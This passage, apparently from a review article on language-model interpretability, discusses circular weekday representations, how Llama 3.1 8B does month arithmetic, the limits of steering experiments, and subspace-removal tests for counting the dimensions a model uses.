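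A position on an arc could instead mean that the model is unsure between two days. The team tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the activations stayed near one day's spoke but moved toward the center, and their average radius shrank by 21–27%. This suggests that the plane has two meaningful coordinates, one for the day and one for how strongly the text indicates that day. The evidence is clearest for days two or three apart. Neighboring days matter most for the arcs, but their spokes are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly.

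The last test used 32,799 excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. The raw activations typically lay 0.65 times the ring's radius from the center of their own day. The centers of neighboring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart, so many points must have fallen between the spokes. Gupta and colleagues suspected that the preceding text was moving all seven days together, so they replaced the last word of every excerpt with each of the other days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The typical distance fell to 0.23 times the radius, and seven distinct clusters appeared.

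This correction is reasonable because a shift that all the days share cannot distinguish one from another. But every excerpt ended in one of seven words, which already favors seven clusters. A harder test would use text that implies a time between two days without naming either.

Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to weekdays, which may be unusually discrete because they have seven separate names. They suggest color as a better candidate for a continuous representation. Josh Engels and Eric Michaud from the first team and Thomas Fel from the second commented on a draft. Neither team appears to have published a reply by early December 2026.

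### A circle beside the calculation

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B calculates with days and months by ordinary addition rather than by rotation around a ring. For "six months after August", it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. With rotation, a model would add three days to Wednesday by turning three-sevenths of the way around the ring, whether or not the ring is continuous. Small networks trained only on clock-like arithmetic do calculate with circles.

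To locate the calculation, they trained a procedure to find a small subspace that they could copy from one prompt to another with a predictable effect on the answer. The month and the number of months to add both reach the end of the prompt before layer 18, and their sum appears there after that layer. They could not reliably find a circle for the answer at this position until layers 22 to 25, after the sum had appeared.

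They then copied activations between tasks. When they copied the subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". When they copied it from "six months after August" into an addition problem, Llama output 14, or sometimes 114. Llama often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October". But when they copied activations from months questions that Llama had answered wrongly into an addition problem, it gave the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time, so in those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

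Llama does use circles in the addition, but it stores the sum as waves with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20, rather than 7 for days or 12 for months. A wave usually takes up two linear dimensions, one for its sine and one for its cosine. The wave of period 2 takes up only one, because its sine is zero at every whole number. These four periods therefore take up 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 dimensions for one variable, the sum. For weekdays, the subspace that worked best had eight dimensions, the most that the team allowed.

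The result also shows that grouping activations by answer can hide differences in how the model represents the sums. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September, but Llama represents them differently at layer 18. An analyst who averaged the activations for each month would merge the two sums before counting dimensions.

Switching off just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in that part of the layer, reduced Llama's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others left it at 86%. The evidence for the waves is less complete. Editing the waves changed the answer only when the team made them ten times their natural size, so other parts of the activation probably contribute. They also studied only one model and only questions that involve addition.

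These findings are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the day at its own token in early layers. A model can read the day from a ring, convert it to a number, do the addition elsewhere and produce another ring near the output. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, after the sum and the circle for the answer had both formed. They list manipulating intermediate quantities as future work.

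### What steering can't settle

A steering effect shows that a direction matters, but not how many other directions also matter. If a model's output depends equally on ten directions, steering along any two of them will change it, and so will steering along most combinations of the ten. An effect from steering along valence and arousal therefore doesn't show that the output depends on only those two dimensions.

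An intervention can also push activations to values they never reach naturally. When Engels and colleagues replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average, they created activations that no ordinary sentence would produce. They also moved Mistral's activations to the middle of the circle and to twice its radius, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle. This shows how Mistral responds to such activations, but they may never occur when it processes text.

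More subtly, an intervention can succeed through an unintended pathway. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed how in 2023, and *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) summarizes their result. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first records whether a text is about Monday (1) or Tuesday (−1), but later layers ignore it. The second would change the model's answer if it were nonzero, but it is always zero in ordinary text. The activation is then (1, 0) for Monday and (−1, 0) for Tuesday.

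Suppose a researcher studies the diagonal direction, (1, 1), which looks like a weekday direction because the two days have different positions along it. To give the Monday activation Tuesday's position on the diagonal, the researcher subtracts (1, 1), which produces (0, −1). The answer changes because the second coordinate is no longer zero. The researcher would conclude that the model gets the day from the diagonal, although neither coordinate transmits the day to the output in ordinary use.

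Even if a model uses a plane, the axes an analysis finds in it may not be meaningful, because an analyst can rotate them freely and still describe the same plane. *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* tests axes by comparing a model's response to a push along one candidate direction with its response to a push along a mixture of two. Directions from contrasting prompts and from sparse autoencoders had more effect than their mixtures. Principal components, which served as a control alongside random directions, did not. If this result holds more widely, PCA may find a plane that a model uses but not the axes within it to which the model is especially sensitive.

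### Removing the claimed dimensions, or keeping only those

A stronger test of a claim about k dimensions is to remove them and measure what the model can no longer do, or to remove everything else and measure what it still can. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the k dimensions, and h is the activation, then

remove: h − UUᵀh

keep only: UUᵀh

Deleting any k directions may do some damage, so researchers repeat the test with random subspaces of the same size. In *Shape Happens*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) used a milder test that added noise instead of deleting directions. Adding noise to the subspace that held a model's representation of dates and times reduced its accuracy from 81% to 45%, while the same amount of noise in a random subspace changed accuracy by about half a percentage point.

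A random subspace of equal size is a weak control when the subspace has few dimensions. On average, two random directions out of 4,096 contain about 0.05% of the variance, while the leading plane of a concept space contains far more. Removing that plane therefore changes the activation much more, which could do more damage whatever the plane represents. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) reports that learned planes had 24 to 319 times the effect of random ones, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to what the planes represent rather than their variance. Removing one category's learned plane also affected other categories.

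Jiang added a stricter control, using random directions that contain nearly as much variance as the tested direction. When one of these was removed, a model lost at most 0.4% of its accuracy above chance, so variance does not explain any larger loss from removing a tested direction.

Removing a direction also doesn't guarantee that the information is gone. If an activation stores the same value twice, as (y, y), deleting the first coordinate leaves y in the second. Jiang trained classifiers to read a quantity from a model's activations, deleted the direction that each classifier used, and trained new classifiers on what remained. The new classifiers were about as accurate as the old ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed a larger subspace meant to capture which language a text is in, and a new classifier could still identify the language.

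Jiang therefore deleted one direction after another until no classifier did better than chance or the deletions reached a limit. One task was to say whether the number of ones so far in a string is odd, which is a single yes-or-no variable. In small models with 128 coordinates, erasing this variable took between 66 and 100 directions on average, and some models reached the limit of 100 with the answer still partly readable. For this and a similar task, removing one direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the larger subspace lowered it by 78–98% in nine of ten cases, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by at most 4%. The number of directions that contain a variable can therefore far exceed the number of variables.

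This approach becomes harder to interpret as the subspace grows. On a third task, involving nested brackets, removing 100 random directions reduced accuracy by 31% to 64% because little of the activation was left. In two pretrained models with 768 coordinates, Jiang removed up to 256 directions and usually could not erase the variable completely. Removing them still reduced accuracy on the odd-or-even task by 71% and 89%, compared with 1–2% for random subspaces.

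Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran both halves of the test on Llama 3.1 70B in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave the model descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and tested whether it produced the right word. They looked for a subspace in which the arrangement of concepts stayed the same from the middle layers onward, and chose its number of dimensions with a permutation test related to parallel analysis. Keeping only this subspace barely changed performance, except in the final layers.

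Removing the subspace did more harm than removing a random one. In the worst-affected layers, the log-probability of the correct word fell by more than 1, which reduces the probability to about a third. But the model did not fail completely, and adding examples to the prompt reduced the damage. Xu and colleagues infer that other parts of the activation contain some of the same information. The subspace was therefore nearly sufficient but not strictly necessary, and running only one half of the test would have been misleading.

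Another control is to remove a subspace taken from a different model. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) studies networks that solve the same problems in two languages. It describes removing the subspace for one language while the network works in the other, then repeating the removal with a subspace from a separately trained network. The second removal tests whether the directions are specific to one model or interchangeable among networks that solve the task.

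Researchers can count dimensions by repeating the removal for several values of k and finding where performance levels off. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) did this with a model that controls a robot, removing the subspace that distinguishes basic movements. As the subspace grew through four sizes, the robot's success rate on new tasks was 46%, 30%, 28% and 27%. With random subspaces it stayed between 57% and 61%. Nearly all of the further drop came from the first increase in size, so the later dimensions mattered little for those tasks. The result applies only to the behavior measured, since the same removal lowered success on familiar tasks only from 84% to 79%.
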